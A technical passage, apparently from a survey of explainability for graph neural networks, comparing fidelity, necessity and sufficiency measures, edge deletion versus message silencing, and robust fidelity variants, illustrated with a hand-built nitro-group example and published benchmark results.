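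The margin $\gamma$ is 0.5, so $L_f$ reaches zero only if the kept subgraph gives the original label a lead of at least 0.5 in probability. This changes the answer in the two-nitro example. With the logistic function from the previous section, the three-bond mask gives "positive" a probability of 0.62, a lead of only 0.24, while keeping both groups gives 0.82, a lead of 0.64. If we compare only hard edge masks and count each bond once per direction, the mask that keeps both groups has the lowest loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 13. The experiments used values of $\lambda$ from 20 to 1,000, so the practical version of CF² would favour both nitro groups here, while its stated conditions favour three bonds.

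*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* compares explainers using two percentages. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of graphs for which the model predicts the original label from the explanation alone. The probability of necessity (PN) is the share for which the predicted label changes when the explanation is removed. The overall score is their harmonic mean, $F_{NS} = 2 \cdot \text{PN} \cdot \text{PS} / (\text{PN} + \text{PS})$.

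The harmonic mean, $F_{NS}$, is low if either percentage is low, but it can't show whether the same explanations pass both tests. If half the explanations are only sufficient and the other half are only necessary, $F_{NS}$ is 50% even though no explanation is both.

### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, use a quantity from causal inference that puts both tests into one event. For an explanation $\xi$,

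$$\text{PNS}(\xi) = P\big(Y_{\xi^c} \neq \hat y,\ Y_{\xi} = \hat y\big),$$

where $Y_\xi$ is the label the model gives when the explanation holds and $Y_{\xi^c}$ the label it gives when the explanation doesn't hold. In general, knowing the probability of each half does not determine the probability of both together. But there is a lower bound, and their explainer, NSEG, searches for the explanation that maximises it:

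$$\text{PNS}(\xi) \geq \max\big\{0,\ P(Y_{\xi^c} \neq \hat y) + P(Y_{\xi} = \hat y) - 1\big\}.$$

If the two events have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, the probability that both happen is at least 0.7. The bound is exact under monotonicity, which rules out cases where the explanation loses the label and its alternative keeps it. At least one of the two events then always happens, so the probability of both is the sum of their probabilities minus 1.

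The same arithmetic applies to CF²'s published percentages. The table shows three explainers on Mutag₀, a set of 2,301 molecules chosen so that a benzene ring with a nitro group accounts for the label. The fourth column gives the smallest possible share of explanations that passed both tests.

| Explainer | PS | PN | Both, at least | Average edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 97.4% | 71.8% | 69.2% | 15.0 |
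| CF-GNNExplainer | 7.5% | 96.3% | 3.7% | 7.7 |
| CF² | 100% | 97.4% | 97.4% | 15.0 |

GNNExplainer looks for sufficient subgraphs and CF-GNNExplainer looks for small deletions that flip the label, so each did well on the measure that matched its objective. CF² was the only one of the three that optimised both objectives, which gave it an advantage on a score that combined the two measures. Results were weaker on NCI1, a dataset of compounds tested against lung cancer cells. CF² kept an average of 17.7 edges, more than half of a typical molecule, yet only 64% of its explanations preserved the label. PN was above 92% for all four explainers in the test, so it barely distinguished them.

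Cai and colleagues object that CF² balances necessity and sufficiency with hand-set weights, so its explanation may not be the most necessary and sufficient one. The choice of weights may matter less than they suggest, because in the CF² experiments on two datasets, every tested value of the weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gave better explanations than either extreme.

A bigger difference is what each method means by "the explanation doesn't hold". CF² considers one alternative, the graph without the explanation. For NSEG, an edge explanation fails to hold whenever the graph has any other set of edges, so there are many alternatives and the method has to sample them. Suppose NSEG sampled all the other edge masks in the two-nitro example with equal probability. For each of the 56 sufficient masks, including the whole graph, 72 of the other 127 masks get a negative label, so the bound would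 be 72/127, or 0.57. If removing the explanation is the only alternative, the bound is 1 for the 40 masks that meet both of CF²'s conditions and 0 for the rest. The bound therefore depends heavily on how the alternatives are sampled.

### Fid− and Fid+

Most evaluations report the same two tests under the names Fid− and Fid+, short for fidelity. Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, give a version that counts labels. They used it for node labels, but the formulas carry over to $N$ whole graphs $G_i$ with explanations $R_i$:

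$$\text{Fid}^- = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[g(R_i) = g(G_i)\big],$$

$$\text{Fid}^+ = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[g(G_i \setminus R_i) = g(G_i)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A good explanation has a low Fid− and a high Fid+. In this version, Fid+ equals PN and Fid− equals 1 − PS. Amara and colleagues combine the two in a "characterization score", which Zhang and colleagues describe as a weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−. With equal weights, the score equals $F_{NS}$.

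Another version measures the change in the probability of the original label. Fid+ is then $|p(\hat y \mid G) - p(\hat y \mid G \setminus R)|$, and Fid− is the same with $R$ in place of $G \setminus R$. When $R$ is one nitro group, both label-based scores are 0, but both probability-based scores are 0.20, because removing either group lowers the probability from 0.82 to 0.62.

*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) drops the absolute value and subtracts Fid− from Fid+ to get an overall score. The original probability cancels out, which leaves $p(\hat y \mid R) - p(\hat y \mid G \setminus R)$. One nitro group scores 0, since the explanation and the rest of the graph give $\hat y$ the same probability.

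Papers also do not always use the names Fid+ and Fid− in the same way. *QGShap* (2025) uses Fid+ for the score when the important nodes are kept and Fid− for the score when they are removed. Zhang and colleagues introduce Fid+ as the change after removing the important parts, but then describe it as how well the important subgraph preserves the prediction. Comparing published numbers therefore requires checking the formula first.

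A high Fid+ means that the output changes a lot when the explanation is deleted. Di Mauro and colleagues point out that this shows the output is sensitive to that particular deletion. It doesn't establish that the explanation matches a known rationale.

### Degrees of sufficiency and necessity

Fid− and Fid+ test just two graphs per explanation, the one with everything else gone and the one with the whole explanation gone. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues use a definition that averages over many partial changes. Let $\Delta(G, G')$ be 1 if $G$ and $G'$ get different labels and 0 otherwise. Let $p_R$ be a distribution over graphs in which $R$ is intact and something in its complement has changed, and $p_C$ a distribution over graphs in which the complement is intact and something in $R$ has changed. Then

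$$\text{Suf}(R) = \exp\big(-\mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}[\Delta(G,G')]\big),$$

$$\text{Nec}(R) = 1 - \exp\big(-\mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}[\Delta(G,G')]\big),$$

and the degree of faithfulness is their harmonic mean. Azzolin and colleagues write that Nec is 1 when every change to $R$ flips the label, but the formula gives $1 - 1/e$, about 0.63. Suf can't fall below $1/e$, about 0.37. The highest possible faithfulness is therefore about 0.77.

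The next table gives the label-based scores for the two-nitro example. The Suf test deletes two random bonds from the complement (or nothing if it is empty), and the Nec test deletes two random bonds from the explanation.

| Explanation | Fid− | Fid+ | Suf | Nec | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One nitro group | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One N–O bond from each group | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
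| Three N–O bonds | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Both nitro groups | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| The whole graph | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

For both groups, the four N–O bonds form six pairs, and four of those pairs flip the label. The expected change is 4/6, so Nec is $1 - e^{-4/6}$, or 0.49. The whole graph has 21 pairs, and the same four flip the label, which gives 0.17.

### Why a smallest sufficient subgraph can score zero

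One nitro group is a smallest sufficient subgraph and a prime implicant explanation, yet its faithfulness is 0. Azzolin and colleagues prove that this can happen even with the earlier rule "the graph has an edge". If a graph has several edges, deleting a one-edge explanation leaves the others, so the label doesn't change. Nec is therefore 0, which makes the harmonic mean 0.

A more general result explains both cases. An explanation can have a non-zero Nec only if it overlaps with every prime implicant explanation of the prediction. If it misses one, that prime implicant lies in the complement, so it remains after any deletion from the explanation and, by definition, guarantees the label. In the two-nitro graph, a necessary mask must include at least one N–O bond from each group. Under the rule "the graph has an edge", every edge is a prime implicant, so only the mask with all the edges can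 be necessary.

Azzolin and colleagues also state the converse, that overlapping with every prime implicant is enough for a non-zero Nec, but their proof doesn't cover it. Whether it holds depends on which deletions the test includes. If the test deletes one bond at a time, an explanation made up of both nitro groups gets a Nec of 0, since no single deletion flips the label. The converse holds if deletions of every size have some chance of occurring. When the explanation overlaps with every prime implicant, its complement contains none, so at least one way of deleting part or all of the explanation must change the label.

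An explanation gets the maximum Suf score exactly when it contains a prime implicant, again provided that the test can make every possible deletion.

Prime implicants sometimes do well on necessity. In the earlier graph with 50 red and 30 blue nodes, removing a prime implicant of 30 red nodes leaves 20 red against 30 blue, so the label flips and the explanation is both sufficient and necessary. A single red node is also enough to get the label on its own, but removing it leaves 49 red nodes and doesn't change the label. Necessity drops to zero when some other part of the graph can produce the label by itself.

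According to Azzolin and colleagues, a smallest sufficient subgraph shows a minimal reason for the label, while a faithful explanation shows all its possible causes. Faithful explanations are intractable to find and can be "prohibitively large", so Azzolin and colleagues don't conclude that everyone should switch to them.

### Measures that disagree

The pair made up of one N–O bond from each group has the highest faithfulness in the two-nitro table, 0.74, although it doesn't get the right label on its own. Its complement has five bonds, and only one of the ten ways to delete two of them breaks both groups, so Suf is 0.90. If the test deleted the whole complement instead, Suf would drop to 0.37 and faithfulness to 0.47, below the 0.65 for both nitro groups, which would reverse the ranking without any change to the model or the masks.

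Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs*, prove that such gaps can be as wide as the scale allows. They fit the common measures into one template, in which measures differ in how they measure a change in the output and which changes they make to the graph. For example, Fid− deletes the whole complement, while a variant called RFid− deletes random parts of it.

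The proof starts with a set of changes under which an explanation is perfectly sufficient, then replaces them with a single graph that still contains the explanation but gets a very different output. This works whenever such a graph exists, which according to the paper is often the case in practice. No such graph exists for a prime implicant if the test only makes deletions and only checks the label, so the Suf of one nitro group is 1 whichever bonds the test removes.

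They also ran an experiment on Motif2, a synthetic dataset in which each graph consists of a base, such as a ladder or a tree, and a motif that determines the label. The explanations came from LECI, GSAT and CIGA, three models that select a subgraph as part of making the prediction. One version of Suf replaced the complement with that of another graph and deleted random edges, while the other only deleted random edges. The table gives the scores out of 100, averaged over five training runs, for graphs like the training data and for graphs with an unfamiliar kind of base.

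| Model | Familiar, replace and delete | Familiar, delete only | Unfamiliar, replace and delete | Unfamiliar, delete only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 | 82 | 83 | 88 |
| GSAT | 78 | 84 | 76 | 79 |
| CIGA | 65 | 73 | 85 | 86 |

The top-ranked model depends on the column. Some of this is probably noise, since scores varied by 1 to 9 points across runs and LECI's score is always within 3 points of its nearest rival's. CIGA's rise from a distant last place to first is harder to attribute to noise, but in that comparison the graphs being explained changed along with the test. On a third dataset, of handwritten digits converted to graphs, the models ranked in the same order in all four columns.

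Azzolin, Longa and colleagues conclude that a bank required to certify the explanations for its loan decisions should have to publish the test settings, because it could pick the test on which the explanations look best. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) later tried several measures on explanations they had built to be unfaithful. On MUTAG, the rejection rates ranged from about 5% for Fid+ to 99% for a version of Suf.

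### Scores that ignore irrelevant edges

Fid+ is 1 for the two nitro groups and also for the whole graph, which includes three bonds that have no effect on the model. Because Fid+ deletes the entire explanation at once, adding irrelevant bonds to it does not change the score. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) likewise warns that fidelity measures can favour redundant explanations.

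Deleting edges at random doesn't necessarily help. RFid+ removes each edge of the explanation independently with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.3, a nitro group loses at least one of its N–O bonds with probability $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, and both groups do with probability $0.51^2$, or 0.26. The label flips in 26% of cases whether or not the explanation also includes the carbon bonds, because the N–O bonds are removed independently of them.

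Azzolin, Longa and colleagues prove that Fid+, PN and RFid+ are insensitive to the number of irrelevant edges. Their argument for Fid+ and PN concerns the label of a node in a chain, where a one-layer GNN receives information only from the nearest neighbour. The same reasoning applies to a graph label if the extra edges have no effect in any combination, as with the carbon bonds here.

Their remedy is to delete a fixed number of edges, $b$, from the explanation, so that irrelevant edges use up some of the deletions and lower the score. If $b$ grew with the explanation, the extra deletions would offset the irrelevant edges, whereas if it grew with the input graph, the same explanation would get different scores in different graphs. In their example, an explanation has two edges, only one of which matters. Setting $b$ to 10% of the graph's edges gives one deletion in a graph with 10 edges,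 which removes the important edge half the time, and two deletions in a graph with 20 edges, which always remove it. They therefore set $b$ as a share of the average graph size in the dataset.

They tested this on GSAT's explanations for Motif2, first with the top 30% of edges and then with the top 90%. RFid+ rose slightly, from 18 to 21, for the much larger explanation. Nec, with its fixed number of deletions, fell from 54 to 34. Here $b$ was 30% of the average graph, about the size of the smaller explanation, so the test deleted nearly all of that explanation but only about a third of the larger one.

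However, the corrected score also penalises some relevant edges. In the two-nitro graph, all four N–O bonds play the same role by symmetry, but an explanation with one from each group has a Nec of 0.63, and adding the other two lowers it to 0.49. The added bonds affect the model's prediction, but they are not needed for the smallest deletion that flips the label, so they dilute the score as irrelevant edges do.

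### When only the whole graph is faithful

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues call an explanation strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph affects the model's output, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation does affect it. A strictly faithful explanation is both. They prove that if a GNN is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph-level label is the whole graph.

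This follows from injectivity. If the explanation leaves anything out, altering the missing part changes the output, so the explanation isn't strictly sufficient. If the explanation is the whole graph, there is nothing outside it to alter, and deleting any part of it changes the output. The explanation would be the same for any injective model, whatever its weights, so it gives no information about what the model learned.

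The result depends on injectivity, which the hand-built network for the two-nitro example lacks. Cutting any of the three carbon bonds leaves its pooled number at exactly 2, while cutting any N–O bond lowers it. The mask consisting of both nitro groups is therefore the only strictly faithful edge mask. This explanation is informative because part of the input doesn't affect the network's output.

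It is less clear whether trained GNNs are injective. Designers have a reason to want injectivity, since a GNN needs injective steps to match the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a standard procedure for telling graphs apart. But common designs lose information. With mean pooling, a graph made of two identical, unconnected pieces gives the same output after one piece is deleted. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues themselves cite doubts that a truly injective GNN classifier can be learned. Even without injectivity, if almost every edge in a molecule shifts the probability a little, strict sufficiency will force nearly all of them into the explanation.

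The theorem also requires "output" to mean the predicted probabilities. The proof doesn't work for labels, because a small shift in probability often doesn't change the label. In the two-nitro example, one nitro group is strictly sufficient for the label. But cutting a single bond never flips the label, so no mask, not even the trivial answer, is both strictly sufficient and strictly necessary.

A third assumption is that the test only deletes or alters existing parts of the graph. If it can also add nodes and edges, there may be no strictly faithful explanation, because the test could change the label by adding a pattern typical of the other class.

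In response to their own result, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues say one can relax the strict definition and look for explanations that are "faithful enough" and smaller than the whole graph. Suppose an injective model's probability moved by 0.001 for each carbon bond cut and by about 0.2 for the first N–O bond. The explanation is all seven bonds under the strict definition, but only the two nitro groups if changes below 0.01 count as no change. The approximate explanation is much more informative about the model, but it depends on a threshold that someone has to choose.

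## What removing an edge or a node does to the model

The tests for sufficiency and necessity both remove part of a graph and run the model again. Software can remove an atom or a bond in several ways, and the model's output may depend on the method.

In a molecular graph, where atoms are nodes and bonds are edges, a mask can delete a bond, so that the model recomputes everything that depends on the graph's structure, such as how many neighbours each atom has. It can also keep the bond but set the messages that travel along it to zero. For an atom, it can set the features to zero or delete the atom together with its bonds.

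In the hand-built network for the two-nitro example, all four kinds of removal have the same effect. Whether O1 loses its bond, its message, its features or its place in the graph, N1 receives one oxygen message instead of two, and the pooled number falls from 2 to 1. The effect is the same because this network only adds. Suppose it instead pooled by averaging over the atoms, with a cutoff of 0.2 for "positive". The whole graph would then give 2/8, or 0.25. Deleting the five atoms outside the left nitro group would leave an average of 1/3, so the group would be sufficient. Zeroing the features of those five atoms would keep them in the average, which would drop to 1/8, so the same group would not be sufficient.

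Zero isn't always a neutral value either. If a feature records an atom's charge, zero describes an ordinary uncharged atom. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) describes a related bias, in which replacing parts of the input with a fixed baseline favours explanations made of parts far from that baseline. An essential edge with a low weight can therefore look unimportant.

Published measures differ in what they remove. In the comparison by Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, the unfaithfulness measure zeroes the features of everything outside the explanation, and Fid− also deletes the edges.

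### Deleting a bond and silencing it

Di Mauro and colleagues focus on the difference between deleting an edge and silencing it. In their example, a node has three neighbours and the layer averages the incoming messages, so each message has a weight of 1/3. Deleting two of the edges leaves the node with one neighbour, whose message then has a weight of 1. Silencing them instead sets their messages to zero but still counts all three neighbours, so the remaining message keeps its weight of 1/3.

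N1 is a node of this kind, with neighbours O1, O2 and C1. If the hand-built network averaged messages instead of adding them, N1 would receive (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 2/3. Silencing its bonds to O2 and C1 lowers this to 1/3, which makes N1 look less like the centre of a nitro group. Deleting the same two bonds raises it to 1, which makes N1 look more like one, although it has lost an oxygen in both cases.

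To work out when the operations agree, Di Mauro and colleagues write the weights into the formula for a layer. In the notation of the first section, with $E$ for the set of edges and $c_{uv}(E)$ for the weight on the message from $u$ to $v$,

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{UPD}\Big(\mathrm{AGG}\big\{c_{uv}(E)\,\mathrm{MSG}(h_u^{(l)}, h_v^{(l)}) : (u,v) \in E\big\},\; h_v^{(l)}\Big).$$

They prove that deletion and silencing always give the same output if every layer meets two conditions:

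- Extra messages of zero never change the aggregate.
- Removing an edge never changes the weights on the messages that remain.

The proof goes layer by layer. Both operations start from the same node features, so the remaining messages in the first layer are identical. Their weights are also identical, and the zeroed messages add nothing, so every node has the same vector after the first layer. The same argument applies to each later layer. Pooling can't introduce a difference, because neither operation removes a node.

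A graph isomorphism network (GIN) meets both conditions because it adds up unweighted messages. A graph convolutional network (GCN) multiplies each message by $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$ before adding, where $d$ is a node's number of neighbours plus one. Deleting the bond N1–C1 lowers $d$ for N1 from 4 to 3, which raises the weight on each oxygen's message from 0.35 to 0.41. GATv2, a network with attention, learns how to divide a total weight of 1 among a node's neighbours, so when deletion removes a neighbour, its share goes to the others. Networks that take a plain average fail the condition about zeros, because a message of zero still counts towards the number they divide by.

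If a layer adds its weighted messages, the gap between the two operations at the first layer has an exact form. With $U$ for the removed edges,

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v) \in E \setminus U} \big[c_{uv}(E \setminus U) - c_{uv}(E)\big]\,\mathrm{MSG}(h_u^{(0)}, h_v^{(0)}).$$

The removed messages contribute nothing under either operation, so the sum runs only over the remaining edges, which account for the whole gap. A larger shift in the weights doesn't guarantee a larger gap. If the remaining messages are 1 and −1 and both weights rise by the same amount, the changes cancel.

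Di Mauro and colleagues also measured the gap on untrained models, trying every possible removal on a small irregular graph. The largest difference in the output was 0 for GIN, 0.605 for GCN and 0.715 for GATv2. These results show that the gap can occur, but not how often it matters in a trained model.

### Building with one operation and testing with the other

Explainers also remove edges, usually many times, while constructing a mask. An explainer may silence edges, and an evaluator may then delete them to score the mask. Di Mauro and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether this mismatch affects the scores.

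The rankings come from Integrated Gradients. In this version of the method, each edge has a mask value that rises gradually from 0 to 1, and the edge's score is the average rate at which the output changes with that value along the way. The scores add up to the output with all mask values at 1 minus the output with all of them at 0. In the hand-built network, each N–O bond scores 0.5 and the carbon bonds score 0, for a total of 2.

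An edge's mask can act before the model computes degrees and attention, which corresponds to deleting the edge, or it can scale the finished message, which corresponds to silencing it. This gives two rankings of the same edges. Each ranking was tested by removing its top 10% of edges, then 20%, and so on up to 50%, and recording at each step how far the logit (the model's raw score for a label, before conversion to a probability) had fallen. A larger area under the curve of logit drop against percentage of edges removed means that removing the top-ranked edges had more effect.

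Let $F_{a,b}$ be the area for a ranking built with operation $a$ and tested with operation $b$. The experiment compares the two rankings under each test:

$$C_{\text{del}} = F_{\text{del},\text{del}} - F_{\text{sil},\text{del}}, \qquad C_{\text{sil}} = F_{\text{sil},\text{sil}} - F_{\text{del},\text{sil}}.$$

If both differences are positive, each ranking does better under the operation it was built with. The sum of the differences, the interaction, measures how much the comparison between the rankings depends on the test. It can be positive even if one ranking does better in both tests.

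Di Mauro and colleagues tested 22 of the 27 possible pairings of nine datasets with three architectures. For each pairing, they trained 40 models, using ten random seeds at each of four depths, and explained up to 50 test graphs per model. Nine pairings used GIN, for which the theorem predicts no gap. The largest gap there was about 0.00001, which is rounding error. This control makes a bug in the code an unlikely explanation for gaps elsewhere. Of the other 13 pairings, they set aside the two on Tox21, a toxicity dataset, because the models had barely learned the task.

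The interaction was positive in ten of the remaining 11. In nine of those ten, each ranking had the larger area under the operation used to build it. The table shows five of the 11.

| Dataset and model | $C_{\text{del}}$ | $C_{\text{sil}}$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 | 3.12 |
| MUTAG, GCN | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| MUTAG, GATv2 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
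| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 | −0.26 |

Synth-Dist, where the label depends on how far apart two motifs are, had a positive interaction, but the ranking built by silencing had the larger area under both tests. BA-2Motifs, where the label depends on whether a graph contains a house or a five-node cycle, was the only combination without a clear interaction. Its average also doesn't show that the interaction varied with depth, from 0.43 with two layers to −0.92 with four.

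The measured interaction also depends on the choice of output. When Di Mauro and colleagues measured the fall in probability instead of the fall in the logit, the interaction on BA-2Motifs became positive, and the one on SPMotif, another synthetic dataset, was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The results for GNNExplainer are less clear. The version in PyTorch Geometric applies its mask after the model has computed the weights, so it silences edges. Di Mauro and colleagues tested its rankings with both operations and found different areas in seven of the 11 combinations, five larger under silencing and two larger under deletion. They then built a second version that applies the mask before the weights are computed. Each version did better under its own operation in only four combinations. GNNExplainer's rankings also vary between restarts, so this is weaker evidence than the results for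 Integrated Gradients, but it suggests that matching the test to the explainer won't always favour the explainer.

Di Mauro and colleagues don't declare either operation correct. Deletion suits questions about a different graph, such as what the model would predict if two users had never replied to each other. Silencing suits questions about the model's computation on the existing graph, such as how much one message contributed. Deletion can produce chemically implausible molecules, and silencing can produce internal values that never occurred in training. The experiment can't separate the effect of attention from that of the kind of data, because all three GATv2 combinations involve molecules.

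### One bond or two arcs

The results so far come from ranking the two directions of each edge, called arcs, separately. When Di Mauro and colleagues instead treated each edge as a single unit and added the scores of its two arcs, the interaction was positive and each ranking did better under its own operation in all 11 combinations. On BA-2Motifs, the interaction changed from −0.26 to 0.33.

This is partly because adding the scores of an edge's arcs changes the ranking. Suppose one edge has arcs that score 0.6 and −0.5, and another has two arcs that score 0.2 each. The first edge has the highest-scoring arc, but it ranks below the second because its total is 0.1 and the second's is 0.4.

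Removing arcs one at a time also creates half-edges, which are one-way connections that no graph in an undirected dataset has. If the arc from O1 to N1 is removed and the reverse arc remains, O1 still receives messages from N1 but no longer sends any back. In a network with several layers, N1's information can still reach O1 and affect the output through pooling.

Removing the same percentage of arcs or of whole bonds can also remove different amounts of evidence. In the hand-built network, only the four arcs from an oxygen to a nitrogen matter, so they rank as the top four of 14. The top 20%, rounded up, is three arcs, and removing any three of those four makes the label negative. With whole bonds, the top 20% of seven, rounded up, is two bonds, and as the previous section showed, removing a pair of N–O bonds makes the label negative for only four of the six possible pairs. Arcs and bonds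 therefore give different curves for the same model, even though the same bonds matter in both cases.

### Lost evidence or a strange graph?

Whichever operation the test uses, it may give the model an out-of-distribution graph, one unlike those in its training data. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, give the example of a nitro group in MUTAG, which has only two edges, whereas the model was trained on much larger molecules. A model that is accurate on whole molecules may not give sensible output on a fragment of three atoms. If the output changes, it may be because the mask removed evidence, or only because the remaining graph is unlike the training data.

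Amara and colleagues used a control that separates the two causes. In their synthetic dataset BA-HouseGrid, a graph's label depends on whether it contains houses or grids, and these motifs contain about 6.5% of the edges. They removed the edges outside the motifs first. This takes away no evidence, so accuracy should have stayed the same, but it fell. It also fell on MUTAG.

A correct explanation can also look wrong because the graph left after removal is unlike those the model was trained on. Amara and colleagues found that a GIN trained on MUTAG labelled fragments that explain toxicity as non-toxic, and that the vectors it produced for them after pooling lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules. They also ranked explainers by how little the predicted probability changed when only the explanation remained, and random edge scores came first on BA-2Motifs. On a dataset of handwritten digits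 converted to graphs, the top-ranked explanation was a deliberately inverted answer that gives the highest scores to the edges outside the digit.

The problem also appears with node labels. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) cut soft masks down to their most important edges on a synthetic dataset and ran the model on what was left. The label changed for 19% of GNNExplainer's explanations, 18% of PGExplainer's and 39% of CF-GNNExplainer's. The last figure is unsurprising because CF-GNNExplainer searches for edges that are necessary for the prediction, not sufficient for it. For the other two, the changes might come from poor masks or from strange fragments, and the percentages don't show which. Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend moving on to the next-best explanation whenever the label changes. This ensures that the chosen explanation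 keeps the original label, but it also discards any correct explanation that the model labels differently in isolation.

Running the model on a subgraph shows whether the subgraph gets the label on its own, even if the subgraph is strange. But the result is not reliable evidence of what the model used in the original graph.

### Removing less

Zheng and colleagues begin by judging an explanation within graphs that really occur and contain it, never in isolation. Among those graphs, the rest of the graph should add almost no information about the predicted label. Checking this directly would require the probability of every possible graph, which nobody knows for real molecules. As a practical substitute, they use Robust Fidelity, the source of the RFid+ and RFid− scores in the previous section, which runs the model on graphs that have lost only a few edges.

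Let $E_\alpha(\cdot)$ be a random selection that includes each edge with probability $\alpha$, and let $y$ be the graph's label. Then

$$\text{Fid}^{+}_{\alpha_1} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \mid G) - p(y \mid G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(R))\big],$$

$$\text{Fid}^{-}_{\alpha_2} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \mid G) - p(y \mid R \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus R))\big].$$

Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary Fid+ and Fid−. Zheng and colleagues used $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, so each edge in the part being tested had a 10% chance of being removed. They averaged over 50 samples.

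To check the measure, they damaged the known motif in each graph by dropping some of its edges and adding others. They then computed the rank correlation between each measure and the number of edges changed. As the damage grows, Fid+ should fall and Fid− should rise, so their ideal correlations are −1 and 1. The table shows the results for graph labels.

| Model and dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid− |
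|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The robust versions are perfect in all four rows, but the ordinary ones are badly wrong only for the GCN on MUTAG. A GCN recomputes its weights after a deletion and a GIN doesn't, so the changed weights may be part of the problem there, although the experiment didn't test this. On one of the node-label datasets, every fidelity measure, robust or not, ranked the GIN's explanations almost exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the GIN generalised poorly on that task. The whole check also depends on the model using the motif. If the model relies on something else, an explanation closer to the motif isn't a better account of it.

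Removing only a few edges makes it harder to detect evidence for which the model has backups, and the difficulty grows with the number of backups. When the explanation was both nitro groups, a 30% chance of losing each edge changed the label in 26% of samples. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the share falls to $(1 - 0.9^2)^2$, or 3.6%, which is about two samples in 50. In about two-thirds of the samples, no N–O bond is removed. For TNT, which has three nitro groups, the label changes in 0.7% of samples.

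*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) takes a similar approach to sufficiency. Its test samples subgraphs that contain the explanation and checks whether the model still predicts the same class. This is a spot check of the prime implicant condition, which requires the same prediction for every such subgraph. A model with a rare exception among millions of these subgraphs would probably pass, since the sample is unlikely to include the exception.

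### Training the model on damaged inputs

Another option is to make the model better at handling damage. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the model, which means continuing its training, on inputs that have randomly lost up to a share $\beta$ of their elements. The test then never removes more than that share. If the input has $n$ elements and the explanation has $s$ of them, the fraction removed is

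$$\alpha^{+} = \min\Big(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\Big) \quad\text{from the explanation, or}\quad \alpha^{-} = \min\Big(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta n}{n-s}\Big) \quad\text{from the rest.}$$

The defaults are $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Because the removals during fine-tuning are random, one copy serves for every explainer.

The fine-tuning can make a large difference. When Zheng and colleagues blanked 10% of the pixels, one image classifier's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 41.8%, while the fine-tuned copy's went from 73.1% to 73.0%. To test the measure, they added increasing amounts of noise to explanations from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights image regions. Removing the top pixels should have less effect as the noise grows, so the ideal correlation between noise and fidelity is −1. Ordinary fidelity had a correlation of 0.81, meaning it tended to give noisier explanations higher scores. Robust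 Fidelity had 0.20, and only F-Fidelity, at −0.60, had the correct sign. All three measures did well on text classifiers, apparently because those models can handle missing words without fine-tuning.

The experiments covered images, time series and text, but no graphs, and small graphs raise two difficulties. The first is rounding. With $\beta = 0.1$, a graph of seven bonds may lose 0.7 of a bond, which rounds down to zero, so no bond would ever be removed from the explanation. A molecule with 30 bonds may lose three, which is workable. The second difficulty is that fine-tuning keeps the original label on each damaged input. If a 30-bond molecule has a single nitro group, removing three random bonds breaks the group 19% of the time, but the training data still labels the result mutagenic. This encourages the model to rely on other signs of mutagenicity. The problem is probably milder for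 images, because removing a tenth of the pixels rarely removes the subject.

The cap lets F-Fidelity indicate how large an explanation should be, which Robust Fidelity cannot do. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, F-Fidelity's version of Fid+ rises until the explanation includes all the most important elements and eventually falls as it takes in less important ones, so the turning point can indicate the right size. The fall happens for much the same reason as with Nec when the number of deletions is fixed, because the extra elements take up some of a limited number of deletions.

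The fine-tuned copy differs slightly from the model under study, though. In an experiment with values of $\beta$ up to 0.5, larger values made the copy more tolerant of damage but made its predictions agree less with the original's. Zheng and colleagues chose 0.1 as a compromise.

### Retraining without the explanation

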